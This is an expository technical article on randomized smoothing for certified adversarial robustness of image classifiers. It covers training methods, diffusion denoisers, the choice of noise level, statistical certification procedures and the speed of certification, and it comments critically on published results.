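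The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Dividing each axis of a CIFAR-10 image into two parts gives 2^3072 cubes. Prior knowledge about the boundary can greatly reduce this number. For example, if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, two balls of noise around that point are enough to find its angle and compute the perfect certificate. Real networks have far more complicated boundaries. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest that a limited number of noise distributions might suffice for networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, but they do not prove this. They also did not implement a certificate, because finding the worst classifier that fits many measurements is a hard optimization problem.

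## Training the base classifier and setting the noise level

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier gives nearly every noisy copy of an input the same label. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the classifier must give the true label to at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. If it is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every photograph, the majority vote is always correct, but the certified radius at the same σ is only 0.32.

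### Why clean training leaves small margins

Smoothing uses noise far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In a 224 by 224 colour image, noise of σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, but 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.9. Cohen and colleagues observed that noisy images therefore hardly overlap with natural ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to label them correctly or consistently.

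The usual procedure replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so it gives no certificate to a label with less than half of the votes, even if that label has the most votes and is correct.

### Training on noisy images

*Gaussian augmentation* adds fresh noise to every training image, normally with the same σ that the smoothed classifier will use. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks this way, and Cohen and colleagues followed them. For an image x with true label y, training reduces −log F_y(x + noise), where F_y is the softmax score for y. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this loss over many draws is at least −log of the average score, so training lowers an upper bound on the loss of the smoothed score. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The bound can be loose. If two noisy copies have scores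 of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, but the loss of their average score is 0.69.

Besides the stability training that Li and colleagues used, there is Jeong and Shin's *consistency regularization* (2020), which compares the noisy copies with one another. If F̄(x) is the average of the scores over noisy copies, the penalty is

λ · E[KL(F̄(x) ‖ F(x + noise))] + η · H(F̄(x)),

with weights λ and η. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL penalizes disagreement between copies, and the entropy H penalizes an average that is spread over several labels. A network that confidently gave every image the same label would pay no penalty, so the ordinary loss on the true label has to stay in the objective.

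Salman and colleagues' method of 2019, called SmoothAdv, trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. A vote count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, which is why the attack works on average softmax scores:

1. Add several noise samples to the current image x′, which starts at x.
2. Average the network's scores for the true label over these copies.
3. Move x′ in the direction that lowers the average fastest, keeping it within a chosen ℓ2 distance of x, and repeat.
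4. Train the network on noisy copies of the final x′.

Ordinary adversarial training would attack the network's score on a single image, which may have little effect on the vote over noisy copies. A weak attack during training can lower certified accuracy, but it can't invalidate a certificate, because the certificate depends only on how the trained network labels noisy copies.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected published ImageNet results in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius for the best of several noise levels, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets:

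| Training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Consistency regularization | 50% (55%) | 44% (55%) | 34% (55%) | 24% (41%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 45% (55%) | 38% (55%) | 28% (42%) |

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, in which SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% with almost no change in clean accuracy. Extra training images raised certified accuracy to 63%.

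### A denoiser in front of an existing classifier

All of these methods train the classifier to handle noise, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for someone who can only query the model. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier f, so the radius formula still applies. A poor denoiser lowers p_A but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

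In early experiments with a denoiser, a standard ImageNet classifier reached a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues' specially trained networks.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a *diffusion model*, a type of image generator. Developers train these models by adding Gaussian noise to images and teaching a network to predict what was added. At time step t of the noise schedule, the training image is

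√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing instead produces x + s·z, where s is the noise level on the model's own pixel scale. Multiplying by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · s · z, and the two forms agree when α_t · s² = 1 − α_t, or

α_t = 1/(1 + s²).

The program looks up the time step with this value of α_t. These diffusion models represent pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise level relative to the usual 0–1 scale:

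| σ on the 0–1 scale | s on the −1 to 1 scale | α_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The program then scales the noisy image by √α_t, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to the classifier. It repeats this for thousands of noisy copies and counts the labels. Picking a slightly wrong time step would only lower p_A. Reporting the radius on the −1 to 1 scale would be worse, because it would double every published figure.

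A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of steps, each of which removes some noise and adds back a little less. Carlini and colleagues found that using many steps produced sharper images but often changed what they showed, because fresh noise destroys information about the original and the model replaces it with plausible detail. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. It also takes far less computation, which matters because each certificate requires denoising thousands of noisy copies of the image.

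The fresh noise seems to be at least part of the problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, switching from one denoising step to a deterministic sampler with 35 denoiser evaluations per image raised one standard network's accuracy on denoised images from 36% to 54%, and a vision transformer's from 51% to 54%.

Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improved accuracy at each level. For CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60% of the time after denoising when the denoiser had been trained only at that level, and 72% when it had been trained on the full range. With the denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was below 15% on less noisy images (σ = 0.25).

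Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 without training anything, compared with the previous best of 57%. They used a publicly available diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, an image classifier with 305 million. At radius 3.0, however, they certified 13%, while an earlier method that trains several networks together certified 23%.

BEiT-large had been pretrained on additional images, so its results are not due to the denoiser alone. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network trained only on that dataset reached 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 63% for a transformer pretrained on more data. Briefly fine-tuning the smaller network on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 64%, so on this small dataset fine-tuning compensated for the lack of extra training data.

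### One noise level for all images

A correct label needs a probability of Φ(r/σ) to be certified at radius r. For r = 0.5 this is 0.977 at σ = 0.25, 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1.0. More noise thus relaxes the requirement, but it also hides the content of the image and lowers the probability that the network achieves. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results of 2019 show the balance between the two effects:

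| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The original table lists σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. This must be an error, because 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. Later comparisons, including Jang and colleagues', pair the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with a clean accuracy of 44%, which is the figure for σ = 1.00.

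Published tables usually pick the best σ separately for each radius, so a row of high numbers may describe three classifiers, no one of which achieves them all. Carlini and colleagues also give the full results for each noise level on ImageNet:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
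| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.2σ, even if the network gets every copy right.

If only one of these classifiers can be deployed, σ = 0.5 seems the sensible default. Its certified accuracy is 3 percentage points lower than that of σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5, but 54 points higher at radius 1.0. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 17 points, which is worthwhile only if the threat model includes perturbations larger than 1.5. An off-the-shelf diffusion model also makes it possible to try intermediate values without retraining, whereas earlier work used only three noise levels because each needed its own network.

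### Fine-tuning on denoised images

If the denoiser estimates the noise z as ẑ, the denoised image is x + s(z − ẑ), as Hedayatnia and colleagues show. The error in the estimate is multiplied by s, so at high noise levels the classifier receives images quite unlike its training data. Fine-tuning on denoised images helps, but some of them no longer show the original object. For example, the denoiser may turn a noisy image of a dog into an image of a cat, and fine-tuning then trains the classifier to label that cat as a dog.

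Jang and colleagues leave such images out. During fine-tuning, they produce several denoised copies of each training image and train only on the copies that the classifier labels correctly. If it labels none correctly, they keep the copy with the highest score for the true class. They add an adversarial loss only for images whose copies are all labeled correctly. The method changes 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier.

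In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1.0, the full method reached 48% clean accuracy and 32.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Plain fine-tuning on all denoised images gave 54% and 28%, respectively. Applying the adversarial loss to every image gave 11% clean accuracy, barely above random guessing.

Hedayatnia and colleagues train on difficult cases instead of avoiding them. They draw noise at random, change it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result. The method resembles SmoothAdv, but its attack changes the noise instead of the image. It may avoid the collapse that Jang and colleagues saw because it normally takes only one small step away from random noise, which probably leaves most objects recognizable.

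The table compares ImageNet results at equal ℓ2 radii. All the methods after 2019 use the same 552-million-parameter denoiser.

| Method | Classifier | Extra data | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | no | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | BEiT-large, 305M parameters | yes | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
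| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | ViT-B/16, 87M | yes | 10,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | BEiT-v2 base, 87M | unclear | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2026 | BEiT-large, 305M | yes | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are the highest in every column, but they certified only 100 test images, compared with Jang and colleagues' 1,000, so each of their figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The differences between the two at radii 0.5 and 2.0 could easily be due to chance, while the 10-point lead at 1.5 is more likely to be real. At radius 3.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 29%, more than double the 2019 and 2022 figures.

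The last row of the table describes a single classifier that picks a noise level for each image, so it is at a disadvantage against rows that use the best σ for each radius.

On CIFAR-10, which classifier has the higher certified accuracy depends on the radius. Jang and colleagues certified 80% at radius 0.25 and 40% at radius 1.0, using a large pretrained transformer. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 70% and 47% at the same radii with a much smaller ResNet-110.

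The table omits *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) because its radii don't seem comparable. The paper combines noise with layers that limit how far two inputs can move apart, and reports 56% at radius 0.5 and 41% at 1.0 on ImageNet. But it lists 36.8% at radius 0.5 for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5, which is almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues reported at 1.0, so its ImageNet radii may be on a different scale.

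Their theory also has a gap. They prove that each block of the network at most doubles distances and conclude that a stack of blocks does too. But two such blocks in sequence can multiply a distance by four, so their certificate for the whole network needs a further argument.

### A separate noise level for each image

A clear photograph of a common object may stay recognizable under noise of σ = 1.0, while a cluttered one may need σ = 0.25. This difference makes it appealing to certify each image at several noise levels and keep the largest radius.

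Suppose a program chooses σ from the input. For the stop-sign photograph, it chooses σ = 0.5 and certifies "stop sign" to radius 0.6. An attacker then changes the photograph by 0.3. The certificate correctly guarantees that the vote at σ = 0.5 is still "stop sign", but the program chooses σ again for the altered photograph. It may choose σ = 0.25, which gives a different classifier whose vote could be "yield sign". *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of this flaw in earlier methods that set the noise from the input.

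A proof that accounts for changes in σ can allow only very small ones, because a base classifier can detect a small change from the total amount of noise. If such a classifier returns the leading label with probability 0.90, raising σ by 1.6% on CIFAR-10 can reduce that probability to 0.50, even if the image does not change. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an increase of 0.23% is enough. A certificate that uses only p_A has to cover this classifier, so σ would have to be almost constant. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann reached a similar conclusion in 2022, finding that worst-case proofs based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma allow almost no variation in the noise.

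Other researchers avoid the problem by recording the ball around each certified image and the σ used there, then giving any later input inside that ball the same σ. This is valid, but an answer can then depend on which images arrived earlier, and the program cannot process inputs in parallel. Jeong and Shin's multi-scale method (2024) tries a fixed series of noise levels and keeps the largest σ that yields a certificate, which is often more noise than the image needs.

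### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun, Mao and Vechev solve the problem in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by treating the choice of σ as a classification task of its own. An *estimator* network assigns each image one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They smooth this estimator too, with a fixed σ at least as large as the largest level on offer, and certification proceeds as follows:

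1. Take the estimator's majority vote on the noise level, and certify a radius R_σ within which that vote cannot change.
2. Smooth the image classifier with the chosen level and certify a radius R_c for the label.
3. Report the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Within the reported radius, the program chooses the same σ for every input, so the classifier behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed one. The paper attributes its flexibility to a proof based on Lipschitz continuity, but the half-space proof would work as well because σ is constant within that radius.

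Either certificate could fail by chance in sampling, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 when σ = 1.0 and 99% of 100,000 copies get the leading label.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues computed a rough certified radius for every training image at each noise level, using 100 noisy copies. Levels with larger radii get larger target weights, so training penalizes a slightly worse σ much less than one at which the image can't be certified. On ImageNet, this preparation alone took about 5,400 GPU-hours. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with their method takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

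The paper emphasizes relative gains over the multi-scale method. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises from 39.2% to 45.3% at radius 0.5 (a relative gain of 15.6%), from 28.5% to 34.2% at radius 0.75 (20.0%), and from 21.3% to 24.7% at radius 1.0 (15.7%). On ImageNet, the relative gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or between 3 and 7 percentage points.

The comparison with fixed noise is less flattering. Sun and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet without fine-tuning, and obtained these certified accuracies:

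| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-scale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Fixed noise of σ = 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even though the dual method was fine-tuned. At radius 2.0, fixed σ = 1.0 is better. On CIFAR-10, fixed σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning is also better than the dual method up to radius 1.25. The dual method gives one classifier that certifies some inputs at all of these radii, but a user with a particular radius in mind would do better with a well-chosen fixed σ.

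An estimator that always found the best σ, and whose own radius was large enough, would do at least as well as any fixed level. The losses must therefore come from wrong choices of σ and from images where R_σ is smaller than R_c. The losses grew when there were more levels to choose from. With only 0.25 and 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 48%. Adding 1.0 reduced it to 41%, and adding 0.75 as well reduced it to 35%. Part of the decline probably comes from the estimator's own noise, which has to match the largest level available.

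### Spreading the noise over several steps

Lyu and colleagues' Adaptive Randomized Smoothing adapts to the image without certifying any intermediate choice. It extends the rule for combining two noisy copies of an image to k steps with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, which together have the same guarantee as a single copy with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k².

The values of 1/σ² for the individual noisy copies add up to the total 1/σ². A total of σ = 0.5 gives 1/σ² = 4, which allows two copies at σ = 0.71 or ten at σ = 1.58. The rule is exact because the trade-off functions for Gaussian noise combine in this way.

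Splitting the budget helps only if an early step reduces the noise a later one needs, which can happen against ℓ∞ attacks. If the first step finds that only a quarter of the image matters and the second step masks the rest, an attacker who can change each value by t now produces an ℓ2 perturbation half as long, so half the noise gives the same protection. Suppose the budget allows a single copy at σ = 1.0. The program can use half the budget on a first step at σ = 1.41 and the other half on a second step, restricted to that quarter, at σ = 0.71. The important part of the image then gets less noise in the second step than it would have in the single copy.

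An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the unmasked part of the input, so masking does not reduce the effective perturbation in the worst case. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, along with its fixed division of the budget.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* extends the accounting to a diffusion model and an ℓ2 attacker. The model starts from pure noise and refines it into an image step by step, guided by noisy readings of the input. Each reading uses part of the budget, and the amount can depend on the results of earlier readings, provided that the total stays within a preset limit. When the budget runs out, the partly refined image has less noise than the noisy copy that Carlini and colleagues' one-step method starts from. The model can then continue denoising without the input, because these later steps are post-processing.

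The 2025 experiments used 250 ImageNet images, the BEiT-large classifier and σ of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The version that stopped when the budget ran out had the best clean accuracy. Continuing without guidance, which adds random variation unrelated to the input, lowered clean accuracy.

Taking five votes instead of one reduces this variation. It raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. With two labels, voting makes the more likely label even more likely to be chosen. If the remaining random steps lead to the right label 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time, which allows a larger radius. If they lead to it only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

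## Estimating the probabilities and issuing a certificate

The radius formula requires p_A, but a program can only estimate it by counting votes. The program therefore uses a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true value.

### CERTIFY, line by line

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. It takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, an image x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and a permitted failure probability α. Their usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

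1. Classify n₀ noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count the votes k for the guessed label.
3. Compute a lower bound on that label's probability from k, n and α.
4. If the bound is at most 1/2, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the label with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

Step 3 uses the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934. It is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes out of n is exactly α. If the true probability were any smaller, a count as high as k would be even less likely. The bound uses the binomial distribution, not a normal approximation, so it is valid for any n. It equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Statistical libraries often return a two-sided interval that puts half of the error on each side, so Cohen and colleagues' code sets the error to 2α and keeps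 only the lower end.

Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The bound is 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, and the radius is 0.63. With the same share of votes, smaller samples give smaller radii:

| Noisy copies | Votes | Lower bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

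If p_A were known to be exactly 0.90, the radius would be 0.64. For an image like this one, the last 99,000 copies add only 0.07 to the radius.

The copies in step 2 must be new because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the program chose the label before counting its votes. Suppose two labels each have a true probability of 1/2. For each label, the bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α. A program that picked the winner and computed the bound from the same votes would certify whichever label's bound exceeded 1/2, so its chance of error could reach 2α.

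If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the only consequence is normally that the program issues no certificate. For example, if two labels have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, a guess based on 100 copies is wrong about 16% of the time. The wrongly guessed label will then almost certainly get less than half of the votes in the second sample, so the program abstains. The right guess would have given a radius of only 0.11σ.

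CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's probability. It uses 1 minus the lower bound on p_A as an upper bound. This makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when the remaining votes are spread over many labels, but Cohen and colleagues found that those votes usually go to a single runner-up, so the reduction is typically small. With votes of 90%, 7% and 3%, bounding all three probabilities separately, each with a failure probability of α/3, would raise the radius from 0.63 to about 0.68. When the leading label has less than half of the votes, CERTIFY cannot certify any radius.

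### What the failure probability refers to

For any fixed image, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α, where the probability is over the noise that the program draws in one run. This guarantee holds even for images that an attacker has crafted, provided that the attacker could not predict the noise.

A certificate's failure probability is the probability that its lower bound on p_A is too high, not the probability that an attack succeeds. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change g's label. Even if the bound is too high, the label may still be stable, because the radius formula allows for the worst possible classifier.

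The share of issued certificates that are false can exceed α. For an image with two labels at exactly 1/2, CERTIFY abstains at least 99.9% of the time, but every certificate it issues is false. Running the program ten times on one image and keeping the largest radius can raise the chance of error to nearly 1%.

A stricter α shrinks the certified radius only slightly. For the stop sign with 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.632 to 0.628.

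### The sampling ceiling

Even a perfect vote gives a limited radius. If all n copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the p for which n votes out of n have probability α. That probability is pⁿ, so p = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 the ceiling is:

| Noisy copies n | α^(1/n) | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
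| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies of the input, but the formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would take 24 million. If just one of 100,000 copies is classified differently, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

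Because of this ceiling, certified accuracy at a given σ drops abruptly to zero beyond some radius. A user who needs a larger radius can raise σ or n, and raising σ takes much less computation if the network can tolerate the noise.

### PREDICT, for an answer without a radius

A deployed system often needs only g's label. Cohen and colleagues' second procedure, PREDICT, classifies n noisy copies and compares the votes for the two most common labels. It then runs a two-sided test of whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than g's is at most α.

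If α = 0.001 and all votes go to two labels, PREDICT needs a split of at least 67% to 33% when n is 100, and about 55% to 45% when n is 1,000. PREDICT does not require a majority, so a label that leads by 45% to 5% easily passes, although CERTIFY would abstain.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the results were:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
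| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 produced answers for another 11% of the images, but most of those answers were wrong. With 100 copies, the procedure abstains mainly on images that g mislabels, so it loses little accuracy. (The paper's appendix text gives the abstention rate for 10,000 copies as 4%, but its table and the main text give 1%.)

In 2019 PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies on a consumer graphics card. CERTIFY took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. At 110 seconds each, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. Certification is still slow on faster processors because base classifiers have grown too. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured 123.5 seconds per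 ImageNet image for a vision transformer on an A100, a data-centre processor.

PREDICT has a weakness that the certified radius does not reveal. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to reduce the leading label's probability to slightly above 1/2. The label g(x) is then unchanged, but PREDICT abstains on most attempts. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leader keeps a comfortable lead. For example, the leading label keeps a probability of at least 0.60 up to

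σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.60)),

which is 0.25σ less than the usual radius. For the stop sign at σ = 0.5, it falls from 0.63 to 0.51. Within the smaller radius, PREDICT with 1,000 copies would abstain only about once in a thousand attempts.

### Stopping early

CERTIFY uses 100,000 copies of every image, even when the first few hundred would be enough. The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only if it is checked once, so a program cannot keep checking it as votes come in and stop when it is high enough. Each additional check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to push the bound too high. With ten checks at α = 0.001, the chance of error can approach 1%. For the same reason, a program cannot draw more copies when 100,000 turn out to be slightly too few.

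Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − α. The simplest construction recomputes the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^k copies it uses a failure probability of

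α/(k(k + 1)).

These values add up to α over all k ≥ 1, so the program may stop at any point or continue indefinitely. Recomputing the bound after every copy would divide α among far more bounds and make them wider. Between powers of two, the previous bound remains valid and is not much worse than a new one would be.

To certify the stop sign at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, without finding the largest possible radius, the lower bound on its probability must exceed Φ(1) = 0.841. If "stop sign" steadily receives 90% of the votes, the bound passes this level at 1,024 copies, about a hundredth of the usual 100,000. If the program kept going to find the largest possible radius, it would certify 0.626 at 65,536 copies, compared with 0.632 from a bound computed once at 100,000. The program can also track upper bounds, which let it stop early on images that it cannot certify.

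The number of copies saved depends on how far p_A is from the required level, since halving the distance roughly quadruples the number needed. An image whose p_A is very close to that level may need more than 100,000 copies.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a version of Voráček's method based on betting cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 hardly changed, going from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet. The guarantee still holds for each image separately, so this method is the first way to save time that is worth trying.

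An ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound does not have its stated confidence when the stopping time depends on the votes. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with an early-stopping program that makes this mistake. The program checks the votes after each tenth of its budget, stops when more copies seem unlikely to improve the radius, and then computes the ordinary bound.

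Voráček also improves the single-look bound. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the Clopper-Pearson bound usually has a failure probability below α. The improved version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and weights the probability of exactly k votes by W. Its failure probability is exactly α, and no valid bound is tighter on average. When all n votes agree, the bound is (α/W)^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and W = 0.5, this raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

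One side effect of this exactness is that unanimous votes give a bound of 1, and hence an infinite radius, when W falls below α. This accounts for all of the permitted failure probability of one in a thousand, so the procedure is valid, but nobody should believe that particular certificate. The program must draw W only once per image, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would invalidate the bound.

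### Ensembles

A program can also make better use of each noisy copy by making the votes more consistent. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) averages several networks' scores on the same copy and counts the label with the highest average as one vote. The ensemble is then the base classifier, so CERTIFY applies unchanged and the guarantee still holds for each image.

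A simple model shows why averaging networks helps. Suppose the right label's score lead over its only rival is normally distributed across noisy copies of the input, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The lead is positive with probability p_A = Φ(μ/s), so the certified radius is σμ/s. If the leads of m similar networks have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies s by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With ten networks and ρ = 0.6, this factor is 0.8, which raises a p_A of 0.90 to 0.945 and the radius from 1.28σ to 1.60σ. Adding more networks could not raise the radius above 1.65σ, because averaging removes only the variation that the networks do not share.

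Each copy takes ten passes through an ensemble of ten networks, but the ensemble can still certify a larger radius with the same total number of passes. In this model, 10,000 copies through ten networks certify a radius of 1.54σ, while 100,000 copies through one network certify 1.26σ. The ensemble also takes ten times as much training.

Lin and colleagues' comparison includes this method. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the ensemble had a certified accuracy of 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on ImageNet, compared with 21.8% and 34.6% for a single network. The times per image were almost the same. The 2021 paper also introduces adaptive sampling for radii chosen in advance, which may have offset the added computation from the extra networks.

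### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Three methods from 2026 try to avoid most or all of the noisy copies when certifying a new image. Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, calculates approximately what the noise would do to the network's output:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its last hidden layer responds to tiny changes in each pixel.
2. Treat that response as linear. Gaussian noise on the pixels then gives a Gaussian distribution of scores. The method also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the final layer.
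3. Replace the Gaussian with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates lists of label probabilities that add up to 1. A formula called the Laplace bridge supplies its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the leading label has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound and a radius from that count.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds with a compact network. Lin and colleagues also present the method as a way to certify networks trained without noise.

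The statistics in step 4 cover only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one it replaces when the scores vary little, with a constant that they do not calculate. They justify the linear approximation for small noise but do not bound its error. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the radii being certified are around 1.

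Their own results show how large the error is. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, network trained with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Sampling, network trained without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Laplace-Bridged, trained without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 67.0% | 58.2% |

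A certificate at radius 0 requires only that the label's probability exceed 1/2. Sampling 100,000 copies measures a probability near 1/2 to within about half a percentage point, and it put the right label above 1/2 for 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. The new method put it above 1/2 for 85.4%, so its claimed lower bound was almost certainly higher than the true probability for at least 77% of the images. Its improvement over ordinary smoothing comes from this estimation error rather than from extra robustness.

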